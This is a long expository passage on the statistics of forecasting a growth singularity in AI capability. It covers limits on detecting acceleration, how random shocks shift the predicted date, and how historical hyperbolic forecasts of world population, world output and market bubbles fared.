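The short-term accelerations in sea level are real but mostly come from natural variability such as El Niño, so more precise gauges wouldn't remove them. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the best way to detect a lasting acceleration early is to understand that variability and subtract it. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* found that, even with much of the variability removed from 35 climate simulations, uncertainty about the acceleration increases rapidly as the record gets shorter.

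They also recommend fitting the model to data windows of every possible start date and length, which would be an easy check for AI data too. A predicted takeoff date that appears only when the data start in a particular month probably results from that choice of start.

Instead of fitting a quadratic, one can compare growth over successive short periods. Haigh and colleagues tested this by extending sea-level records to 2100 along several assumed paths, with realistic variability added. Comparing ten-year periods worked badly, and would probably not show an unprecedented rate before the end of the century if the sea rose by half a metre by 2100. Periods of about 40 years usually gave the earliest detection.

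The lack of a large measured acceleration does not rule out the highest projections of sea level rise, as some researchers had argued. The extended records show that even a path to two metres would not yet have produced a consistently significant signal at individual gauges. Similarly, a test that finds no AI acceleration does not rule it out. In the invented example, the test misses the acceleration about 80% of the time, even though a real singularity is 4.6 years away.

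### Fast detection and false alarms

A sudden change in pace is easier to detect than a gradual one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from many AI tests into a single capability scale and uses simulated data to test whether the scale can reveal a sudden doubling of the pace of progress. Its method fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and flags an acceleration if the second is sufficiently steeper than the first.

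In the simulation, a speedup across all models was detected within two to three months when noise was moderate. This is plausible given the size of the signal. Simulated capability normally rises by about 0.55 units a year, so doubling the pace adds about 0.14 units in three months, while a typical error in one model's capability is about 0.05. Noise had a larger effect than any other factor tested. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

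This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging cases for further investigation.

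Even a correct alarm would not show that a singularity is coming. Two straight lines on this scale describe steady growth followed by faster steady growth, which has no critical date. Ord adds that the choice of measure often affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but has much less effect on whether it approaches a singularity.

### The best an ideal observer could do

Li and colleagues derive a limit on detecting acceleration that applies even without measurement error. In their model, progress consists of equal-sized improvements that arrive at random times. The arrival rate stays constant if growth is steady and rises by a fixed percentage with each improvement if growth is accelerating.

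The analysis assumes an observer with almost every advantage, who sees each improvement the moment it arrives, starts watching when the acceleration would start, and knows both the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

Let $\ell$ be the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. When $\ell$ is small, the number of improvements the observer must see is about

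$$n \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}.$$

After $k$ improvements, the log rates under acceleration and steady growth differ by $k\ell$, and the wait for the next improvement provides evidence in proportion to the square of that difference. The total evidence from $n$ waits therefore grows as $\ell^2 n^3$. Telling the two cases apart reliably takes a fixed amount of evidence, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to $\ell^{-2/3}$. For example, an acceleration one eighth as strong takes four times as many improvements to detect.

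The table gives their results for the exponents and initial growth rate of the software example, with times in months. The verdict and remaining times are averages, and the last column gives the middle 90% of outcomes.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Time of verdict | Time left | Range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
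| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left. A single 1% improvement provides little evidence, but about 15 of them occur each month at first. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can't recognise the acceleration until less than two months remain, when software has already improved about 500-fold.

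A real observer would do worse. If the initial rate is unknown, a calculation by Li and colleagues suggests that the observer needs about 1.59 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. With 1% improvements, the observer would reach a verdict after about 9 months instead of 6.6, with 7.5 months left. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect. Checking after every improvement, as a real monitor probably would, raises the risk of false alarms and so requires a stricter test.

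We also don't know which row of the table describes AI. Li and colleagues note that nothing observable corresponds directly to the size of an improvement, and that outsiders see model releases and papers, not individual ideas. A release that bundles a hundred small improvements hides when each one arrived. AI companies' private records might come closer to the first row than any data outsiders could assemble.

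### What uncertainty about the returns ratio does to the date

Calculating acceleration from the returns ratio $r$, instead of measuring it, still leaves a denominator that might be zero. In the research feedback equation, the critical date is $1/(\varepsilon g)$, with $\varepsilon = \beta(r-1)$, and the estimates of $r$ extend below 1.

Chan and colleagues quote an estimate that gives a 90% probability that $r$ lies between 0.727 and 2.094. Li and colleagues turn this estimate into a full distribution, keeping $\beta$ and the initial growth rate from the software example. They find a 74% chance that $r$ is above 1, in which case a singularity occurs. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7.4% chance that it exceeds ten.

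The mean wait is infinite, even though every one of these cases has a finite date. When $r$ is just above 1, halving its distance from 1 doubles the wait, so the probability of waiting longer than $t$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$. This is too slow for the mean to be finite, so the median is a much better summary.

The headline median of 17.3 months also leaves out the cases without a singularity, so it estimates when a singularity would come, assuming that one is coming. If the excluded cases count as an infinite wait, the median over all cases is about 27 months.

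Li and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, and any error in the assumed distribution would affect them. The long tail appears whenever values of $r$ just above 1 have some probability, regardless of the distribution's exact shape. Early growth data do little to remove the tail, because these values produce the weakest acceleration.

### Can early data locate a turning point?

A ceiling can also be hard to detect in early data. In logistic growth, the growth rate at 1% of the carrying capacity is only 1% below its starting value. At 10% of capacity it has fallen by 10%, which careful measurements might detect. By then, the turning point, where $x$ grows fastest in absolute terms, is only about 3.2 initial doubling times away, or 14 months if the initial doubling time is 4.5 months.

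Acceleration leaves less warning before the turning point. In the earlier case of software with a ceiling $K$ at a hundred times its starting level, suppose a factor of $1 - x/K$ slows progress. The software then goes from 10% of the ceiling to the turning point in less than five months, and its growth rate is still rising for more than half of that time.

Epidemics offer the most thorough tests of whether early data can locate a turning point. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) fitted logistic curves to data from the first weeks of COVID-19 in Lombardy. The fits from the first two weeks were particularly unreliable, and even later fits poorly predicted the number of infections over the following days.

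The standard epidemic model, SIR, explains part of the difficulty. It divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. At first, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - \gamma$, where $\beta$ is now the rate of transmission and $\gamma$ the rate of recovery. The peak depends on both rates separately, but early data reveal little more than their difference.

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic in a city of ten million in which each infected person initially infects three others. They added noise and fitted the model to the data 1,000 times. Even with data up to the peak, when more than half the population had caught the disease, their estimates of how many people each infected person initially infects ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. They also fitted the model to real cases from New York's first two weeks, assuming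 that tests caught 5% of infections. The best fit matched the growth but implied that people stayed infectious for less than six hours, which makes no medical sense.

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, are somewhat more optimistic about the date of the peak. They measured how much more probable the true value of each quantity becomes after researchers see the data. The true growth rate became more than 25 times as probable after five days. The true timing and height of the peak became more than 20 times as probable by the time the outbreak peaked, so researchers can learn these well before they can separate transmission from recovery. But most of that learning happens once infections have begun to level off. Slow and mild outbreaks were generally the hardest to learn about, although they give researchers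 more days of data before the peak.

These simulations also assume that the researcher has the right model and that its parameters stay fixed, advantages an AI forecaster doesn't have. Epidemiologists at least know the size of the population, which sets an upper limit on infections, but nobody knows the upper limit on software quality.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, show that an early slowdown can look similar whether or not it leads to a peak. Their model adds a lockdown, which stops an epidemic only if it is strict enough. Under a weaker lockdown, growth slows for a while, then becomes exponential again at a lower rate than before. They fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and found only a 26% chance that infections would peak under the measures then in force. Infections peaked around 18 April.

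That was not necessarily a bad forecast, because Spain closed non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. But Castro and colleagues found a wide range of possible futures even when they fitted their model to error-free data it had generated. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range, because small differences between the fitted parameters grow exponentially in the forecast.

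## How does randomness in growth itself shift the date?

Process noise is randomness in the growth itself, such as an unexpected breakthrough or a failed training run. It changes how capability grows and so moves the true critical date, whereas measurement error changes only what a forecaster records. Even a forecaster with perfect data and the right equation would face a range of possible dates.

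Process noise also makes acceleration harder to detect, and more frequent measurement can't fix this. Extra measurements average out independent recording errors, but not the shocks to growth itself, because they only record the same shocks in finer detail. Suppose AI does all the research, as in the earlier software example, and random shocks change software quality by about 10% in a typical month. Over the first six months, the growth rate rises by about 1.4 percentage points a month, but the standard error of that rise is at least 2.4 points, however often someone measures. In this case, only a longer record reduces the standard error, which falls in proportion to $W^{-3/2}$, where $W$ is the length of the record.

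### The 2014 simulations

Yukalov and colleagues add process noise to their model by writing

$$dx = f\,dt + a\,dW.$$

Here $f$ is the speed of growth in the original equation, $W$ is a standard random walk, and the constant $a$ is the strength of the noise. Without growth, $x$ would typically stray by $a\sqrt{t}$ in a time $t$. This noise is called additive because the size of the shocks doesn't depend on $x$.

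In all three sets of simulated singularities, noise of the same strength moves the singularity by a different amount in each run. Every set uses $b = -0.25$ and $x_0 = 1$. The first set simulates loss and cooperation with a long delay, where the critical time without noise is 1.509, and adds noise of strength 0.25. The other two simulate gain and cooperation with a very short delay, where the critical time without noise is 0.371, and add noise of strength 0.5 and 1, respectively.

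They conclude that even weak noise can shift a singularity considerably, but that it has little effect on solutions without one. However, they plot only a few paths for each case and give no distribution of dates, so we can't tell from their results how large a typical shift is, or whether noise makes the singularity earlier or later on average.

### An estimate of the shift and the spread

For weak noise, a short calculation answers both questions. If no more shocks occurred, the time left from level $x$ would be

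$$T(x) = \int_x^\infty \frac{dy}{f(y)}.$$

A small upward shock $\Delta x$ brings the date forward by about $\Delta x/f(x)$. The shocks are independent, so their effects on the variance add up:

$$\text{variance of the date} \approx a^2\int_{x_0}^\infty \frac{dx}{f(x)^3}.$$

The average date also changes, because a downward shock delays the date by more than an equal upward shock advances it. In the first simulated case, raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 at the start makes the singularity arrive 0.28 time units earlier, while lowering it to 0.9 makes it arrive 0.50 later.

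To find the size of this effect, let $m(x)$ be the average time to infinity from level $x$. It satisfies $f m' + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 m'' = -1$. Without noise the solution is $T$. Substituting $m = T + c$ and keeping only terms up to $a^2$ leaves $c' = -a^2 f'/(2f^3)$, which gives

$$\text{average delay of the date} \approx \frac{a^2}{4f(x_0)^2}.$$

The table applies these formulas to the three sets of simulations, treating the very short delay as zero.

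| Signs | Date without noise | Noise strength | Average shift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loss, cooperation | 1.509 | 0.25 | 0.19 later | 0.46 |
| gain, cooperation | 0.371 | 0.5 | 0.01 later | 0.07 |
| gain, cooperation | 0.371 | 1 | 0.05 later | 0.14 |

The weakest noise has the largest effect. In the first case, loss almost cancels cooperation, so $x$ starts growing at a speed of only 0.284. Noise of strength 0.25 is weak compared with $x$ but nearly as strong as the net growth. Under gain and cooperation, which seems closer to AI research, growth starts eight times as fast and the same shock moves the date much less.

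These estimates don't support Yukalov and colleagues' further claim that noise matters more than the length of the delay. Under loss and cooperation, going from no delay to a long one moves the date from about 1.07 to 1.509, or roughly one standard deviation of the noise. Under gain and cooperation, the same change moves the date from 0.371 to 0.576, which is three standard deviations at noise strength 0.5 and one and a half at strength 1.

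The timing of a shock matters as much as its size. In the first case, about 90% of the variance in the date arises before $x$ has risen by a quarter, which takes roughly the first third of the time. Once $x$ has reached 3, a shock of 0.1 moves the date by only about 0.01, because $x$ is then growing so fast that it covers the same distance almost at once. The forecast therefore improves quickly, with its standard deviation falling from 30% of the time left at the start to 15% by the time $x$ reaches 1.25.

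These formulas are approximate and leave out paths that never blow up. While the feedback still reflects the starting value of 1, growth turns into decline below $x = 0.78$. (The earlier threshold of 0.816 was for the starting value.) If the delay is long enough, about 15% of paths fall below 0.78 at some point, and about 7% reach zero before they can blow up. If a population that reaches zero has died out, those paths have no critical date, and the average date over all paths is infinite. The shift of 0.19 is a rough estimate for the remaining paths.

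### A case with an exact answer

One noisy singularity model can be solved exactly, so it is a good check on the approximation. Fogedby and Poutkaradze (2002), in *Power laws and stretched exponentials in a noisy finite-time-singularity model*, study a variable $x$ that falls to zero in finite time because the pull towards zero strengthens as it gets closer. In the solvable case, the pull is $\lambda/(2x)$ and the noise is additive with variance $\Delta$ per unit of time. Without noise, $x$ reaches zero at $x_0^2/\lambda$, where $x_0$ is its starting value. With noise, the average date is $x_0^2/(\lambda - \Delta)$ and the most likely date is $x_0^2/(\lambda + 3\Delta)$.

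For example, if the date without noise is month 10 and $\Delta$ is a tenth of $\lambda$, the most likely date is month 7.7, the median is 9.7 and the average is 11.1. So noise makes the singularity later on average, although a slight majority of paths reach it before month 10. The approximate formulas give nearly the same average, 11.0, but a standard deviation of 4.5 months instead of the true 5.9. The estimates in the table above may similarly understate the spread.

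The distribution of dates has a long tail on the late side. In the solvable case, the probability density at time $t$ falls as a power of $t$, and the average date is infinite when $\Delta$ is at least $\lambda$. If the pull strengthens more steeply near zero, Fogedby and Poutkaradze find that the tail eventually falls only as $t^{-3/2}$. The average date is then infinite for any amount of noise, because the pull has little effect on a path that has wandered far from zero.

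### Progress in random steps

Li and colleagues add randomness to the research feedback equation in a way that resembles research more closely. In their model, which they also use for their detection limits, improvements arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by $1 + h$, and the average wait for the next is proportional to $1/A^{\varepsilon}$.

The critical date is then the sum of infinitely many random waits. If the returns ratio $r$ is above 1, the average waits shrink geometrically and the sum is finite with probability 1. If $r$ is 1 or less, the waits don't shrink and the sum is infinite. This holds for any distribution of improvement sizes, so in this model randomness affects when a singularity happens but not whether it does. The stochastic model of world output in *Modeling the human trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) also predicts an inevitable explosion.

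The result depends on the improvements being independent and always positive, so it doesn't cover setbacks or bad luck that affects many improvements at once.

Li and colleagues calculate the exact distribution of dates for the software example. Without noise, the equation gives 16.65 months. The table lists times in months.

| Size of each improvement | Average date | 5% to 95% range | Standard deviation, as share of average | Chance within 12 months |
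|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 4% | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 37% | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 65% | 20% |

If growth comes in 1% improvements, the date depends on hundreds of waits between improvements, and long and short waits mostly cancel out. If it comes in doublings, the first three waits account for 80% of the variance in the date. If it comes in tenfold jumps, the first wait lasts 15 months on average and accounts for 83% of the variance. As in the 2014 model, most of the uncertainty comes from the earliest stage of growth.

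The averages in the lower rows are later because, with large steps, the researchers get no faster until a whole step is complete, which lengthens the early part of the process. Randomness doesn't cause this delay, since the averages would be the same if every wait took exactly its average time. Large steps also make a very early date more likely, though Li and colleagues note that this comparison depends on how they match the starting growth rates.

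Real improvements differ in size, which makes the date less predictable. Li and colleagues prove that, among all models with the same starting rate of improvements and the same average date, the one with equal-sized improvements has the smallest spread in dates. Even rare large improvements can widen the spread considerably. Suppose half of expected progress, measured in logarithms, comes from 1% improvements and half from doublings, so that at the start only about one in 70 improvements is a doubling. Their formulas then give an average date of 17.8 months and a standard deviation of 4.3 months, compared with 0.7 months for 1% improvements alone.

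### Noise combined with a delay

Noise could in principle create or remove a singularity. Feller's test is the usual way to check for this in equations without delay, but delays make the question harder. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) presents the test as the counterpart of the blow-up condition that Osgood proved in 1898.

Busse (2024), in *Stochastic Delay Differential Equations have blow-up solutions…*, studies equations with a single fixed delay and noise that depends only on the present state. Busse proves that, under some regularity conditions, such an equation can blow up if and only if it can do so with the delayed value replaced by a constant, which reduces the problem to one without a delay.

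The 2014 model with cooperation passes this test because its $x^2$ term acts immediately. If all the feedback is delayed, holding the past value constant leaves ordinary exponential growth, and random percentage shocks can't turn that into a singularity. The theorem only determines whether a singularity is possible from some starting history, not its probability or date.

### Why the date stays uncertain as it gets closer

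In the model of Li and colleagues, uncertainty about the date shrinks as the date approaches when measured in months, but not as a share of the time left.

After each doubling, the remaining waits follow the same pattern as before, except that each is 76% as long on average, so the distribution of the time left is a smaller copy of what it was. Between doublings, that distribution stays the same because the waits are memoryless. Having already waited two months doesn't change how much longer the next doubling is likely to take. The expected date therefore slips by one day for every day without a doubling, then jumps earlier when one happens.

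At every stage, the expected time left is 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When doublings take a month on average, the singularity is expected in 4.2 months, and when they take a week, it is expected in 4.2 weeks. These figures assume that $r$ and every other parameter are known exactly. Uncertainty about $r$, which gives the distribution of dates its long tail, adds to this spread.

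Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to put in place and has to be ready before the singularity with 95% probability. Li and colleagues calculate that work on it must begin while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the software example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when AI takes over all the research, so starting then would be too late.

### Which kind of noise suits AI progress?

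Whether the relative uncertainty in the date shrinks depends on how the shocks grow with $x$. The table compares four kinds of weak noise in the hyperbolic equation. The last column shows how the standard deviation of the date, as a share of the time left, changes each time the time left halves.

| Size of random shocks | Meaning | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| constant | the same absolute luck every month | divided by about 8 (for $\varepsilon = 0.39$) |
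| proportional to $x$ | the same percentage luck every month | divided by 1.4 |
| proportional to $x\sqrt{g}$ | the same percentage luck per improvement | unchanged |
| proportional to $xg$ | research itself speeds up and slows down | multiplied by 1.4 |

The additive noise of the 2014 model (first row) is hard to justify for AI. A lucky discovery that adds one unit when $x$ is 1 would still add only one unit when $x$ is 1,000. Additive noise can also push $x$ to zero or below, which makes no sense for software quality. In Busse's delayed population model, noise is proportional to $x^p$, and the population can die out if $p$ is below one half but not if it is above. Additive noise has $p = 0$, while percentage shocks have $p = 1$ and never bring $x$ to zero.

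The second row is the standard model of stock prices. It suits percentage shocks that occur at a steady rate in calendar time, regardless of the pace of research. With shocks of 10% in a typical month, the singularity date in the software example has a standard deviation of about 1.5 months, or 9% of the time to the singularity.

The third row most naturally describes luck in research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, explains that if a random process runs twice as fast, its average progress per month doubles, but its random part grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, because more of the luck cancels. The model of Li and colleagues has this property, as does the solvable equation of Fogedby and Poutkaradze, where $x^2$ behaves like the doubling time in hyperbolic growth. The noise in that equation is additive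 in $x$, but it belongs in the third row when the equation is written in terms of a growing capability. The relative spread of the equation's dates is the same at every distance from the singularity.

These kinds of noise are continuous, so they don't include sudden jumps. Erdil and colleagues show that the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish rose through many small changes between 2013 and 2024, but also jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural-network methods. They suggest models that combine steady growth, small fluctuations and jumps, with heavy-tailed distributions, in which large changes are more common than a bell curve allows. If AI research follows that pattern, a forecaster could learn little about the spread of dates from small improvements, because most of that spread would come from jumps that may not have happened yet.

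The fourth row fits events that slow or speed up the whole field, such as a chip shortage, a legal pause or a large new data center. If all research stops for a month, the date comes a month later, whether the stop is early or late. If a typical calendar month contains between 0.7 and 1.3 months' worth of research, the standard deviation of the date is 1.2 months when 16 months are left and 0.3 months when one month is left. It shrinks in absolute terms but rises from 7.5% to 30% of the remaining time.

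*A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles* (Sornette and Andersen, 2002) uses this kind of noise for prices. A change of variable turns the price into a random walk with a steady drift, and the price becomes infinite when the walk first reaches a fixed level. In this model, though, the risk of a crash rises with the price, and a crash always comes before the singularity.

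They also add an extra growth term, which they describe as a way to simplify the calculation. Without this term, noise in the usual mathematical form would prevent the singularity entirely, however weak the noise was. The usual form assumes that each shock multiplies the value of $x$ just before the shock, while the form with the extra term assumes that it multiplies the value of $x$ during the shock. The second assumption is the realistic one for fluctuations in the pace of research, which last for days or months. Because the form of the noise can determine whether there is a singularity, a forecaster who adds strong multiplicative noise to a growth equation has to check that the singularity still occurs.

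In all these models, a shock permanently shifts the date. That may be too pessimistic for AI, because if one company misses an idea, another may find it soon afterwards. *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) models the opposite extreme. The critical date moves randomly but keeps returning to a fixed average, so delays and advances fade with time. Lin and Sornette designed the model for markets where informed investors have an unbiased expectation of when a bubble will end. In AI research, competition could similarly make up for a missed idea, but it would not make up for time lost to a chip shortage that affected every company.

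## How have dated singularities fared outside AI?

Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, world output and stock prices for more than sixty years, and some of the singularity dates they predicted can now be checked. The best known, 13 November 2026 for world population, passed last month without a singularity. The curve stayed close to the true population for about three decades after publication, although the actual growth rate had diverged from the curve's well before then.

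### The 1960 population forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from an objection to the logistic equation. It suits fruit flies in milk bottles, they argued, because animals that communicate poorly mostly compete with one another. People can form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population $N$:

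$$\frac{N'}{N} = a_0 N^{1/k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{K}{(t_c - t)^k}.$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with $\varepsilon = 1/k$. They fitted the constants by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent $k$ was 0.990 ± 0.009, so each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left. The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The critical date was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years.

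The decimals correspond to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the exact day was a joke and that the paper's error range rules out such precision. Roodman (2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*) suspects that the three authors chose a date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants around it.

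They also calculated that, with the same formula and the population data of their own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own error at about ten years, since they had to extend a record of nearly two thousand years by only 4%.

That 4% makes the extrapolation look much safer than it was. World population grew from roughly 300 million two thousand years ago to 3 billion in 1960, which is little more than three doublings, and the forecast extended that growth to infinitely many. The rulers' forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because someone chose the formula after seeing the data up to 1958.

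Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, a point Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* made in 1960. His paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, according to Umpleby's chronology in *Papers on World Population*. Demographers preferred to project population from fertility and mortality, using methods that mostly assumed stability. The natural scientists who defended the curve emphasised that people who communicate can increase their own resources.

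For a long time, population data supported the 1960 formula. James Serrin revisited it in *Science* in 1975 in "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby followed in the same journal in 1987 with a note called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with the years in which world population reached each billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The 2023 figure comes from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

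| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Date from the latest two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | 2050 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 54 | 2093 |

If population follows a hyperbola with $k = 1$, its inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the critical date. Each entry in the last column comes from extending a line through the inverse populations for that row and the one before it. For the first entry, the earlier point is 1804, when the population was 1 billion. The points for 1927 and 1960 happen to give exactly 2026.

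Both checks in *Science* were right about the population level, which was 12% above the formula's prediction in 1974 and still 6% above it in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also finds population ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994, but later data do not support the model. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to decline around 1993.

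The break was visible much earlier in the population growth rate. According to Roodman, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7%. By the time the formula reached 2.1%, in about 1980, actual growth had been slowing for more than a decade. But a population's size reflects all its past growth, and the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s kept the population above the curve until the 1990s. A forecaster who compared only population size with the curve would have noticed the break at least ten years later than one who compared growth rates.

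The quadratic estimate, $g/g'$, would also have detected the change. Calculated from the average growth rates between successive milestones, it gives a singularity date of about 2010 as of 1960 and 2002 as of 1974, but no date as of 1987, because growth had slowed. The 2002 estimate is less reassuring. It made the singularity look closest when the acceleration had already ended, since the average for 1960 to 1974 still included the fastest years.

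Cohen told Gibbs that the formula had left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children. A reader's comment on Roodman's 2020 essay describes the same mechanism, saying that above some level of income, people stop turning economic progress into more children, and the relation between population and its growth no longer holds. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of that size but expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to achieve.

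The forecast fails even with its stated error of 5.5 years. With a date of 2032, the late end of the range, the formula would still put more than 30 billion people on Earth today. The error measured how closely one curve fit one set of data, and didn't account for the possibility that population would stop following that curve.

### Later fits, later dates

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with data up to the end of the 1990s and found a wide range of dates fitted about equally well. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the acceleration, with exponents that Yakovenko gives as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. When they let the date vary, the best-fitting plain power law had a date of 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. The interactive article *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that even a date around 2100 gives a reasonable fit by eye, with an exponent of 1.17.

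To narrow this down, they added log-periodic oscillations, which are waves around the main curve that become more frequent as the critical date approaches. In their population fits, each gap between peaks is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.8. If the waves are real, their spacing helps locate the date. The best fit gave 2056, but a second solution gave 2079.

They got their main forecast, 2052 give or take 10 years, by fitting eight versions of the population data, each with a few points added or removed at one end. Seven versions gave roughly the same date, but the eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a significantly different one, and they left it out of the range. That version is the closest to a real forecast, because its data stop just as the acceleration does. The 10-year margin therefore measures how much the date moves when a few points change, and all the fits assume that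 a singularity is coming.

Yakovenko fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with an equation that has the same form as the 2014 model with gain and cooperation during its first delay period:

$$N' = \frac{N}{T} + \frac{N^2}{C}.$$

One pair of constants fits the data up to about 1700 and puts the singularity in the year 3130. Another pair fits the data from 1700 to 2000 and puts it in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 with good data and the right equation would therefore have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the one supported by the next three centuries of data. This also casts doubt on the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years.

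After 2000 the inverse population stops falling in a straight line. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak by using

$$N = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}},$$

where $t_s$ is 2030 and $\tau$, here a width and not a delay, is 32 years. Far from 2030 this is practically the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 it flattens out, and population peaks at 8.23 billion. The UN's 2024 report expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

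The data since 2000 show a slowdown, but they are much weaker evidence of a peak. The formula is symmetric around 2030, so its projected fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 simply mirrors the rise from that level in 1998. The height of the peak is also doubtful. Population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at growth of 1% a year, the rate Roodman gives for the late 2010s, it would pass the formula's peak of 8.23 billion in about two years.

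Models that allow for a slowdown in advance have not produced reliable dates either. In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a curve in which population levels off, and predicted that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. Yakovenko recounts that Kapitza changed the date to 2000 after the peak had happened.

### World output

World output has kept closer to the hyperbolic pattern than population has, because rising income per person has partly made up for slower population growth. Roodman fitted a random growth model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The exponent corresponding to $\varepsilon$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about one in $10^{69}$.

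Such extreme confidence is a reason to doubt the model. It accounts for random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters, but it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay so. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before each observation and checking where that observation fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles of those distributions, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, output was unexpectedly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been unexpectedly low since 1960.

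By a rough calculation, recent growth has been too slow for a singularity 28 years away. In a plain hyperbola with $\varepsilon = 0.55$, that date requires growth of 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year. With the same exponent, that rate would put the singularity 50 years away.

The date also depends heavily on which quantity is used. When Roodman applied the same method to population instead of output, the median date moved from 2047 to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Much of the difference comes from the last two centuries. Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence and output rose mainly because population did, so the two series contain nearly the same information for most of history. For output per person, the fit is so poor that the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

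Roodman reports in the less technical account that the fitted model, even when started from the true level of output in 10,000 BCE, puts the median explosion in 1527. Individual simulated histories differ by thousands of years, with one exploding by 3000 BCE and others still not exploding by the year 5000. Most of the precision of the 2047 forecast comes from knowing how large the economy was in 2019.

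Roodman names three things that the model leaves out and that should matter near the singularity:

- Investment and invention take time, which may matter little at 1% growth a year but would matter at 1% an hour.
- People would change how much they consume and invest as growth sped up.
- The flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior limits production.

In one simulation that includes natural resources, faster growth uses them up and output collapses to zero just as the explosion approaches.

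### Stock prices and breaking materials

Population and world output each have only one history, so a forecaster gets one chance to be right. Financial bubbles are more common, and Johansen and Sornette list about thirty that earlier work had described with accelerating curves and log-periodic oscillations. The list includes the bubbles before the US crash of 1929, the world market crash of 1987 and the Nasdaq crash of 2000, as well as 21 in South American and Asian markets. Each curve covers one to eight years. In these fits, the price usually stays finite at the critical date, and only its rate of change becomes infinite.

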